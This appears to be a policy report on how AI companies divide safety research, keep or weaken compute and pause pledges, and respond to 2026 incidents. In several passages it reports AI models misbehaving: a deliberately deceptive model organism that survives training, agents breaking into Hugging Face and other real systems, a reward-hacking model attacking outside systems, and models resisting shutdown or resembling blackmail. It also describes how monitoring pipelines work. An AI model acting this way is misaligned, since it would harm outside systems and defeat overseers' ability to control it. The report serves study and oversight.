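Chatbots trained with human feedback are less likely to insult users or explain how to commit a crime, which protects the company's reputation and keeps it out of legal trouble. They are also much better at working out what users want. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favour forms of human feedback research that are ready to use over more speculative ones, such as having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge.

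Companies seem to have less incentive to research interpretability. Few customers notice it, though it impresses the technical staff that companies want to hire. Understanding a model better may help engineers improve it, and some governments are considering rules that would require AI decisions to be explainable. But Anthropic wrote roughly two thirds of the interpretability papers, so the topic's high share of papers may reflect one company's history and values more than any general incentive.

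Companies can also benefit from researching safety evaluations because those that design the tests can influence what regulators later require. These companies may make the tests too easy to pass.

Model organisms of misalignment are near the bottom of the table and offer a company little. The name comes from biology, where researchers study mice when they can't experiment on people. In the summer of 2023, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described an early example at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger was building a version of the company's model that would secretly try to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible while appearing to be an ordinary assistant. He wanted to see whether standard training would remove the deception. In experiments he and colleagues published the following year, it generally didn't.

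Research on a model deliberately made deceptive could help every developer, but the results may also alarm the public, encourage regulation and give a court evidence that the company knew its products might be unsafe. Customers also have no use for the model itself.

Delaney and colleagues already had the counts in the table when they wrote this analysis, so its fit with the table is weaker evidence than it seems. They found almost no incentive for companies to work on control, yet expected the topic to grow if outsiders showed that it worked. A reader of Stein-Perlman's post asked why control wasn't on the list of topics likely to stay neglected, and the analysis doesn't clearly answer that question.

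### How the forecast has aged

Delaney and colleagues forecast that companies would keep neglecting model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design, and that these topics might progress slowly without outside help. They made exceptions for Anthropic, which had pioneered model organisms, and for DeepMind's work on interacting agents.

The later counts of company research described below use different categories, so they can't show whether the forecast came true. However, the forecast was based on the incentives companies faced in 2024, and some of those have changed.

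The prediction about model organisms, which assumed that companies would be nervous about producing evidence of deceptive AI, now looks doubtful. By 2026 Anthropic was warning investors that AI models could resist shutdown, conceal information and behave in ways resembling blackmail, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, which cites a Reuters review of the draft prospectus. A company that sells shares to the public can face legal trouble for omitting a serious risk, so keeping quiet is no longer clearly safer. This applies mainly to Anthropic, which Delaney and colleagues had already treated as an exception.

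Delaney and colleagues thought companies would neglect multi-agent safety partly because nobody knows whom to blame when several developers' systems cause harm together. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 all belonged to OpenAI, so it was clear whom to blame. A developer now has a strong reason to study how large groups of its own agents behave. It has much less reason to study how they behave with a competitor's agents, so companies may well neglect that research, as the paper predicted.

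The prediction about safety by design has probably held up best. Most of this research looks for alternatives to deep learning, the method behind all the leading models, and Delaney and colleagues thought companies would be reluctant to leave it without a well-developed replacement. Companies have even more reason to be reluctant now that developers like Anthropic have signed large contracts for computing power.

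Delaney and colleagues also predicted that companies would study power-seeking more once models sought power in worrying ways. The Hugging Face break-in arguably met that condition, and the White House Accord now calls for companies to stop models from breaking into other systems. Both should make companies more interested in the topic, though they may not have published more papers on it.

### Harms that appear after release

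Delaney and colleagues covered only research on developing safe models, which leaves out much of what can go wrong once people use them. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) looked more broadly in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, adding Meta and Microsoft to the three companies and comparing all five with six US universities. Among 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, they found 1,178 on safety and reliability, of which 383 had an author from at least one of the companies.

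Many papers have authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues divided the credit among them. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company was credited with half a paper. By this count, safety and reliability research made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'.

The companies' safety work increasingly focused on alignment and on testing and evaluation, mostly before release. Their attention to bias had declined, and Strauss and colleagues concluded that only universities still gave it much attention.

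Only 4% of the companies' papers on generative AI matched a search of titles and abstracts for words related to eight kinds of real-world risk or setting, including misinformation, medicine, finance, persuasion and copyright. The 4% is a share of all these papers, not just safety papers, which make up only 16% of them. A keyword search also misses papers that describe the same problem in other words.

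The universities did only slightly better, at 6%. They don't sell chatbots, so commercial pressure can't directly explain why they neglect these risks too. They may lack the data, since the companies hold the records of what users ask and what models answer. Strauss and colleagues think companies have good commercial reasons to keep those records private, because the records could reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation.

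The search found about six company papers and 16 university papers on behavioural topics such as persuasion and flattery, but none on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. By then, lawsuits had alleged that Character.AI's chatbots encouraged self-harm among teenagers who had formed romantic attachments to them.

More recent research suggests that the gap remains. For *Brainrot* (2026), Chalkidis and Søgaard searched about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025. More than 2,000 concerned AI safety, but only ten concerned threats to people's thinking or mental health. Two were about addiction and none were about deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop practising when they rely on AI. Chalkidis and Søgaard also found that the documents seven developers had published about their models since 2022 rarely dealt with either problem.

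Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several reasons, though they say their list relies heavily on their own perception. Regulators already require companies to deal with some of the better-studied harms, such as discrimination. A violent answer, which appears in a single piece of text, is also easier to detect than dependence that develops over months of conversations. One remedy they propose is for chatbots to encourage people to use them less, which a company that profits from use has little reason to adopt. So this work is contested, even though some of it might cost very little.

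### Papers, people and chips

These counts show how companies divide their safety research among topics. The share of a company's total research that is about safety is harder to measure, and attempts to do so have produced very different results.

For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from DeepMind's publications list. A language model read each title and estimated the probability that the work was about safety. Finke then fitted a curve for each company to see how the share of safety work changed over time. The share fell at Anthropic and rose somewhat at OpenAI and DeepMind. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation for safety came mostly from its work around 2023.

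But companies don't publish a representative sample of their research. One commenter on *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* pointed out that none of the three companies publishes most of its work on making language models more capable. Suppose a company runs 100 safety projects and 900 others, and publishes 50 of the safety projects and 45 of the others. Safety is 10% of its research but 53% of its publications. If it later publishes 90 of the other projects instead of 45, safety's share of publications falls to 36%, even though the company does as much safety research as before.

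Something like this could explain Anthropic's decline. Finke himself suggested that the teams behind products such as its coding tool might have become more vocal. Another commenter noted that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate website, which he hadn't searched. DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its main language models, which probably makes safety's share look too small compared with the other two. So the count is poor evidence that any of the three changed its priorities.

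Staff numbers can measure safety effort without relying on published papers. In a March column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) reported an estimate of 373 safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, a little over 3% of their more than 11,000 employees. According to Mint's reprint of the column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the companies wouldn't provide figures, so the business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It counted people working on alignment, security and user protection, as well as those on temporary safety fellowships.

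Glass.ai found 119 safety staff at Anthropic. Anthropic replied that this "materially understates" the number whose daily work is reducing risks from advanced AI. It may well be right, because it had reported in May 2025 that 5.2% of its employees worked in security and closely related roles alone, a higher share than Glass.ai found for all safety work across the four companies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also thought the estimates were too low, but none of the three offered a better number.

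The definition of safety work affects the count at least as much as the search method does. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, which counts only technical safety researchers, estimates 30 full-time positions at DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Glass.ai's total implies about 254 people at those two companies and xAI together. Different defensible definitions could support the claim that companies neglect safety or the claim that they take it seriously.

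Anthropic said that safety received 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development during a sample week in July 2026. The share was 12% in the AI-driven part of that research, The Indian Express reported.

The 6% leaves out the chips that serve customers, so safety's share of all Anthropic's computing power would be smaller. Gan's model assumes that labs racing at full speed give safety about 9% of their research computing power, which is more than Anthropic gave it in the sample week. But the 6% covers only one week, and some safety work, such as reading experiment results, uses few chips.

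### Why the work gathers where it does

Companies may concentrate on certain safety topics because the work is cheap, helps them sell AI, or is the most promising way to make AI safe. These reasons overlap, since a technique that makes a model behave well is also likely to make it easier to sell.

Cost explains the pattern least well. Researchers can often use small, simple models as model organisms, yet Delaney and colleagues found only one paper on them. Human feedback, the largest topic, can require large numbers of people to judge a model's answers. Interpretability fits the cost explanation better, because much of it doesn't require the largest models. Companies seem to want a quick and fairly certain return more than a low cost.

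Commercial use explains more. It fits the preference for ready-made forms of human feedback and the shortage of work on power-seeking, since a model that avoids gaining resources or pursuing goals persistently may be a less useful agent. It explains interpretability research less well, because the benefits to the business are indirect, and it doesn't easily explain why universities paid nearly as little attention to harms after release. Chalkidis and Søgaard argue that universities largely follow the industry's lead because companies have more money and computing power and draw away technical talent. If so, commercial interests could shape academic research too.

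The third explanation is credible. Researchers first developed training on human feedback as a safety technique, and its commercial value became clear later. Many people went into alignment because they feared that advanced AI could escape human control, and Hubinger's work on a deceptive model is hard to explain without that fear. Strauss and colleagues criticise this outlook for drawing attention away from present harms, but someone who holds it would work on alignment rather than misinformation even with no product to sell.

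The evidence seems to fit best with researchers' beliefs deciding which topics get started and commercial value deciding which ones grow, but this is a guess from incomplete counts. In a better test, independent experts would first rank topics by how much harm the research could prevent, without knowing how much companies publish on each. If companies neglected highly ranked topics that were cheap to study but had no commercial value, cost and promise would not explain the neglect well. Records of rejected research proposals would help even more, because they would show what each project would have cost and why managers turned it down.

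Proposals to funds for independent research offer a rougher comparison, because a fund's priorities influence what people propose. If proposals to the Alignment Project, which OpenAI helped to fund, were concentrated in the same topics as company papers, that would suggest the topics are promising, or at least that researchers inside and outside companies think so.

### Whether pledges shaped the pattern

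Neither Delaney and colleagues nor Strauss and colleagues tested whether companies changed research topics after signing a pledge. Human feedback was already an established technique before the White House commitments of July 2023, so those pledges can't have created companies' interest in it, though they could have strengthened or weakened it.

Safety evaluations are the topic most closely tied to pledges, because frontier safety frameworks rely on tests of what a model can do. If pledges strongly steered research, work on evaluations should have grown after the first frameworks appeared in late 2023. Delaney and colleagues published their list of papers, so anyone can check the dates, but nine papers are too few to show a trend.

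Counts of papers may also miss much of the safety work that pledges produce. Companies usually publish their safety tests in a report that accompanies a new model. Strauss and colleagues excluded those reports for Anthropic and OpenAI, and Delaney and colleagues counted only research papers. By these counts, a company that moved ten researchers from writing papers to testing models for a launch would appear to be doing less safety work. This would be crowding out if the research suffered, but nobody could tell it from a real cut by counting papers alone.

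Research on bias is a more direct test, because the White House signatories promised to prioritize research on societal risks, including bias and discrimination. Yet Strauss and colleagues found that company attention to bias had waned by March 2025. Chalkidis and Søgaard found that developers' documents about their models had consistently covered discrimination. Companies may therefore have kept checking their models for bias while publishing less research on its causes. The promise to prioritize the topic specified no amount, and it doesn't seem to have kept bias prominent in their research.

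Anthropic's prospectus offers some support for the worry about crowding out. According to The Indian Express, the company told investors that safety research competes with model development for limited computing power, money and skilled researchers. In the several-task model, rewarding one kind of safety work can take effort from another when resources are limited. However, the prospectus describes competition between safety and capability research, not between safety topics.

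Regular figures on the computing power used for each safety topic would help settle the question. If Anthropic repeated its July measurement every month with this breakdown, outsiders could see whether a new pledge brought additional computing power to a topic or moved it from another.

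## What happened when pledges became costly

Anthropic's 6% is a share of computing power it had already used. In 2023, OpenAI promised a share in advance, but within a year it had disbanded the team that was supposed to use it. Four leading developers have also promised, in different words, to hold back a model they couldn't make safe, and all four have since weakened those promises. Keeping either kind of pledge could have cost a company far more than a round of red-teaming or a published report.

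### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a new team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, a senior researcher, would lead the team, which aimed to solve the problem in four years. OpenAI wrote that it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down the announcement, it described the pledge as "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

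OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" in July 2023, so the promise doesn't grow with the company. It promised this "over the next four years" without specifying how much was due each year. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a Fortune investigation, Kahn (2024) reports that one person familiar with the team's work said nobody ever told the team how to do the calculation. The promise could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

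Suppose a company has secured 100 units of computing power a year when it makes the promise, and its capacity then doubles every year. The table shows the share of its actual capacity that safety research would get under each reading.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total capacity | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,500 |
| 20 units every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 5.3% |
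| 5 units every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| 2 units a year for three years, then 14 | 2% | 1% | 0.5% | 1.8% | 1.3% |

Even on the most generous reading, the company could keep its promise by giving safety research about a twentieth of its computing power over the four years. On the other two, it would give little more than a hundredth. (If "secured" included chips that the company had ordered but not yet received, the starting figure would be larger and the promise worth more.)

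The announcement was also vague about which teams would get the computing power. OpenAI dedicated it to the problem of controlling superintelligent AI, called the new team its main research bet, and expected "many teams" to contribute. OpenAI could therefore have counted work elsewhere in the company toward the 20%.

### What the team received

About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It had to compete for a share of the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between budget meetings, but executives routinely turned this team down.

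These sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. But Leike said publicly after resigning in May 2024 that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman as chief executive and Altman returned. Another said the team had been short of chips from the start.

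OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's questions, but Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, replied publicly to Leike. They thanked him and said OpenAI needed to keep strengthening its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They emphasized testing models already in development much more than theoretical work for more powerful ones.

Two years later, the New Yorker published the profile *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?*, which its writers discuss in the Lawfare podcast episode *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026). According to a second-hand summary, daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, the profile put the team's share of OpenAI's computing power at 1–2%. Altman told the magazine that his "vibes" didn't fit with much of traditional AI safety work,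 according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. He was explaining why so many safety researchers had left, not responding to the 1–2% figure.

The 1–2% figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether it refers to the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023 or to everything it had later. The figure is consistent with reading the pledge as 1% or 2% for three years and the rest in the fourth, but the team never reached a fourth year. OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024 and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members within the company. After that, OpenAI could have kept the promise only through other teams, and it is not known to have published any accounting of such work.

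The pledge may still have led to some additional spending. In December 2023, the team published experiments on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, though Kahn's source said the shortage of chips held back its more ambitious ideas. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports a former OpenAI researcher's estimate that the number of staff working on the safety of human-level AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16 by August 2024. This is one person's estimate, and people who left that group may have been doing useful safety work elsewhere.

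Anthropic's policy later tied its classifiers to the release of Claude Opus 4, but no OpenAI product had to wait for the Superalignment team's results. The team's main advantage was Sutskever, whom Kahn's sources described as the only member with enough influence to get it more chips. The percentage stated in the pledge gave the team little protection after he lost that influence, because the pledge had no annual schedule and nobody outside the company was checking it.

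### How the promises to pause changed

A commitment to pause can cost a developer far more than a research team does. The table draws on a Future of Life Institute comparison of how four developers' frameworks changed from version to version.

| Developer | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if safety procedures can't keep up | February 2026: delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
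| Google DeepMind | Version 1.0, May 2024: "we would put on hold further deployment or development" | Version 2.0: the response "may involve" a hold. Versions 3.0 and 3.1: no such promise |
| OpenAI | First version: "Only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed" | April 2025: "halt further development" at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards, with room to adjust to rivals |
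| Meta | Version 1.1, July 2025: "Stop" at the Critical level and "Do not release" at the High level | April 2026: "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations" |

Google DeepMind's change is the easiest to follow. The company first changed "would" to "may" in its pledge, then removed the pledge. Its latest framework still says it will release a model externally only after an internal body finds the remaining risk acceptable. This requirement can delay a release, but it doesn't commit the company to stop developing the model.

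Both versions of OpenAI's framework limit development as well as release. But the newer one lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, the overall risk of severe harm must not increase, and OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's. OpenAI itself judges whether the last two conditions are met.

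Meta's new wording may lead to the same decision as the old wording when the safeguards work well, but the decisions differ when they don't. The earlier framework required staff to stop work on a model at the Critical level, while the new one allows them to keep developing it with mitigations in place.

OpenAI added its clause about rivals ten months before Anthropic rewrote its policy, so Anthropic didn't start the retreat. Meta revised its policy six weeks after Anthropic did. Meta may have taken Anthropic's rewrite as permission, or may have been planning the change anyway.

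### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic's change attracted the most attention because the company had done the most to promote such policies. In its original announcement, Anthropic said that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

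Anthropic (2026) presented version 3.0 of its policy on 24 February as an attempt to keep what had worked and correct the shortcomings. Its main argument, quoted by Shapero (2026) in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, was that a pause by only one company "could result in a world that is less safe", because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

When a careful company pauses, it removes the danger from its own models but can leave more of the field to companies that take less care. For that to happen, the company must lose something useful by pausing. It may fall too far behind to study the most advanced models, or lose its influence over how other companies and governments treat them. Its rivals must also continue at nearly the same speed without it.

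Anthropic also said the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that the company had hoped for. In a statement to Business Insider, reported in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. This suggests the original promise was partly a bet that others would accept similar limits. Other developers published frameworks, but their promises to pause were weakening too.

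The argument is plausible, but it doesn't establish that a pause by one company would make things worse. In Gan's model, for example, one lab's restraint lowers the risk, though by much less than a shared rule does. The effect also depends on how long the pause lasts. A company may lose some customers if it stops for a month to improve its security, but a two-year pause may leave it behind the leading developers.

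### What Anthropic offered in exchange

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from its more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. For example, the recommendations call for a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using a model or stealing its weights. Anthropic's own plans include maintaining or improving the ASL-3 protections it first used with Claude Opus 4.

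Anthropic now publishes two regular documents. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for reducing risk, which are meant to be ambitious but achievable and are not firm commitments. Its Risk Report, due every three to six months, explains the dangers the company sees, the evidence about its models, the protections in place and why it believes it should continue.

In the reports, Anthropic must also review earlier decisions and record goals it missed. An outside expert must review a report if it covers models that have crossed the threshold for automating AI research and leaves out information a safety researcher would consider important. The reviewer sees everything Anthropic can legally share and assesses both the analysis and the reasons for the omissions.

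A Risk Report may compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of competitors. If the company relies heavily on this comparison to justify going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from management, must both approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy can approve it.

In effect, Anthropic replaced most of an outcome pledge with several process pledges. The new pledges are easier to check, because anyone can see whether a report came out on time. They also require steady staff work, which the old pledge didn't when no model was near a threshold. But they allow a company to publish a candid report on a serious danger and then continue development.

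By July 2026, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times, reaching version 3.4. Like version 3.0, it lists an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

### The critics' answer

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reported that many people who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises could be trusted. Many expected Anthropic to make some effort on safety but to do nothing that would seriously interfere with its business.

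Whether Anthropic broke its promise depends on how people understood the promise. The policy had always allowed for revision, and the company announced the change publicly. But a commitment to pause is useful mainly when a company would rather not pause. If the company can withdraw the commitment at that point, employees and governments can't rely on it in the situation it was written for.

One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's index wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Another objected that developers no longer have to apply their policies strictly when competitors don't follow similar practices. If every company makes its safeguards depend on its rivals', each can cite the others as a reason to do less.

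Anthropic's condition about a "significant lead" has a similar problem. Only one company can be well ahead of all the others at any time, so if every developer adopted the same wording, at most one would have to delay. None would have to delay in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

A defender could answer that a promise the company no longer intends to keep is worse than an honest weaker one, because it falsely reassures governments. That is a fair reason to rewrite the policy but a weaker one for choosing this replacement, since Anthropic could have limited the length of a pause or specified what rivals would have to do for the pause to continue.

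By mid-2026, several companies had moved toward a collective version of the promise. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. All of them wanted other leading companies, including Chinese ones, to stop at the same time under verifiable terms. None offered to pause first, and the proposals didn't specify what would trigger or end a pause.

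### Whether the revisions moved money

No published figures show that any of the four companies cut safety spending after weakening its promise. Anthropic kept the protections it had already built and took on extra reporting work. Its figure of 6% for safety's share of research computing power comes from July 2026, after the rewrite, and there is no comparable earlier figure.

The companies mostly removed costs they might have faced later. But a promise that has never stopped a release can still affect a budget, because managers plan for the possibility that it will. In the earlier illustration, a month's delay costs Anthropic about $270 million. Suppose executives see a 20% chance that a model will cross a threshold before its safeguards are ready, and expect the policy to delay the release by a month if it does. The expected cost is $54 million, so it is worth spending $30 million now to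 have the safeguards ready.

Now suppose the company rewrites the policy so that it would rarely have to wait while competitors were close behind. If the chance of a delay falls to 2%, its expected cost falls to $5.4 million, which no longer justifies spending the $30 million on its own. The company might still spend it to prevent harm or protect its reputation. If it didn't, the safeguard would arrive later or never, but outsiders wouldn't see a spending cut.

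Anthropic's early preparations for Claude Opus 4 suggest that this kind of planning did happen under the old policy. Evidence about safeguards for the next thresholds would therefore be the most useful for judging the rewrite. If Anthropic keeps missing roadmap goals that its old policy would have made a condition of release, the rewrite probably reduced safety spending. If it meets them on time, the old promise may have added less than its supporters thought.

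The law may also discourage strong promises. California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. They may change the framework, but must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. A company that writes a strict pause commitment into its framework therefore takes on a legal risk that a rival with vaguer commitments avoids. This is less likely to explain Anthropic's rewrite, because Anthropic has a separate framework for legal compliance.

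Developers sometimes pause training without a written promise to do so. Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some training in the summer of 2026 after security incidents. Anthropic had given up its commitment to pause months earlier.

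## Whether pledges or incidents moved resources in 2026

The summer pauses took far more of Anthropic's and OpenAI's resources than publishing a report would have, and both companies publicly explained their reasons. By then, both had been making pledges for years, and both had just had serious incidents. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into real computer systems during tests in an outside partner's environment. Either the pledges or the incidents could have led to the spending, and the dates help show which did.

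### What the companies paused

The table draws on Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and three posts by OpenAI: *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra is a model OpenAI was preparing for release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it practise tasks and rewarding it for completing them.

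| 2026 | Decision | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic moves about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stops work on most new features | Its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences |
| April | Anthropic freezes changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month | Faulty tasks were arriving faster than staff could check them |
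| July | OpenAI stops research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or reach the internet | Incident |
| July–August | Anthropic pauses outside cyber tests of unreleased models, and riskier training tasks for several weeks | Incidents |
| July–August | OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks | Incident; one post also cites a framework threshold |
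| Until 28 August | OpenAI holds back its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Incident and framework threshold |
| 7 August | OpenAI pauses work on Astra that falls short of new security controls | Framework threshold |
| 1 September | OpenAI, having delayed Astra, limits access to its most advanced cyber abilities | Framework threshold |

Neither company cited a customer or a government as its reason. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

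Incidents explain most of the summer's decisions, and the timing supports this. Anthropic began to search its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar. Anthropic's earliest incident dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. In February, Anthropic had also weakened its promise to pause, so that promise can hardly explain why it paused in the summer.

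Neither pledges nor incidents explain the April decisions well. Anthropic made them before it knew of the incidents, and it didn't attribute the decisions to a pledge. It wrote that its new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and that its own use of AI agents had outgrown its access controls. By June, Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap listed security first among the areas needing quick improvement, and warned that many of its goals would take company-wide efforts. The roadmap may have prompted the April decisions, or it may just describe what the company was already doing.

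If each engineer costs $1 million a year, as assumed earlier for safety staff, 150 engineers for three months cost about $38 million. Stopping work on new features may well have cost more. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work, so Anthropic moved these engineers to security only temporarily.

### What OpenAI's threshold added

Astra is the best evidence for the view that earlier pledges decided how companies responded. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal. On 6 August OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out that Astra met this threshold. The next day it announced a pause on any Astra work that didn't meet stricter controls,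 though Astra had played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face.

OpenAI's posts show roughly what the threshold added. The company's new monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tool use by models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its earlier model. After the finding about Astra, OpenAI extended this monitoring to every use of Astra with tools and held Astra to its strictest security level. On 18 August, a significant number of workloads had yet to meet the new standard.

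The threshold probably mattered even more for the release. The break-in happened during an internal test, and OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented it. So the incident gave OpenAI little reason to restrict what customers could do with Astra. OpenAI still delayed the model and at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. It had also prepared stronger safeguards in June 2025, a year before the break-in, as its models approached the framework's "High" threshold for biology.

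It is still hard to say what OpenAI would have done with Astra if its agents had not just attacked another business. That attack would have made any company nervous about releasing a model that was better at hacking, whatever its framework required. OpenAI also decides for itself when a model has crossed the framework's threshold and which protections are enough.

The framework had not prevented the July break-in, which involved a different unreleased model. OpenAI wrote in August that it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. Incidents can therefore change pledges as well as budgets. My best guess is weak without the companies' internal plans, but the incidents seem to have determined when most of the spending happened, while the threshold determined which model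 got the strictest treatment.

### The areas that gained

Most of the new effort went into containing models, monitoring them and securing the systems they run on. OpenAI's monitoring starts with detectors that read a model's internal activity at every step of its output. They pass anything suspicious to more expensive automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. For the most serious alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false and are expected to pause the activity if they can't.

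OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitors. If the monitored work used a quarter of a company's chips, the monitoring would need another 5%. Anthropic's engineers could go back to their products, but monitoring needs this computing power for as long as it continues.

Alignment research also gained, including work on model organisms of misalignment, a topic that Delaney and colleagues had expected most companies to neglect. The summer's incidents gave Anthropic a practical reason to build one, and it deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that rewarded cheating. In simulations, the model would attack outside systems to get a better score, while Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree.

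There is little sign that this work crowded out other safety work. Anthropic moved people to it from product teams and from research on more capable models, and OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority when moving to its new secure systems. But the pauses interrupted some safety testing, because Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations until it had better controls.

Anthropic admitted that its security push had not covered evaluations, especially those in outside partners' environments, where the July incidents happened. The push had focused on what the company had strong business reasons to protect, such as model weights, customer data and its own infrastructure.

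A second gap concerns the classifiers that Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4. They did not run on 133 million contractor chats from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A pledge tied to a product launch had led Anthropic to fund the classifiers, but it had not ensured that they covered everyone using the models. Anthropic's pledge to publish Risk Reports did at least bring the gap to light, in the August report.

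None of the companies' posts on the incidents announces more work on bias, persuasion or dependence on chatbots. This is weak evidence that the companies are neglecting these problems, because they would have little reason to announce such work in a post about a break-in.

### What became of the embedded evaluators

Amodei and Altman both promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with "employee-like access". The break-in helped bring about these promises, but the promises themselves also led to visible steps.

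Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, had begun to receive employee-level access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can demand narrow redactions, and METR can object to those in public.

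Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report, needs approval first.

Anthropic also attached a sum to its promise. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect, but do not commit, to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work, an average of at least $200 million a year each. Accenture also sells help with using AI, so some of the capacity may serve ordinary customers. Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it, and acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. METR accepts no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it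 free use of their models.

OpenAI announced four evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks and terms vary a good deal, as Mowshowitz described in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
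| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the study METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | Study what happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. That comes to 18 working days on site between them. Apollo's team alone should spend roughly 500, which is a large increase in outside scrutiny.

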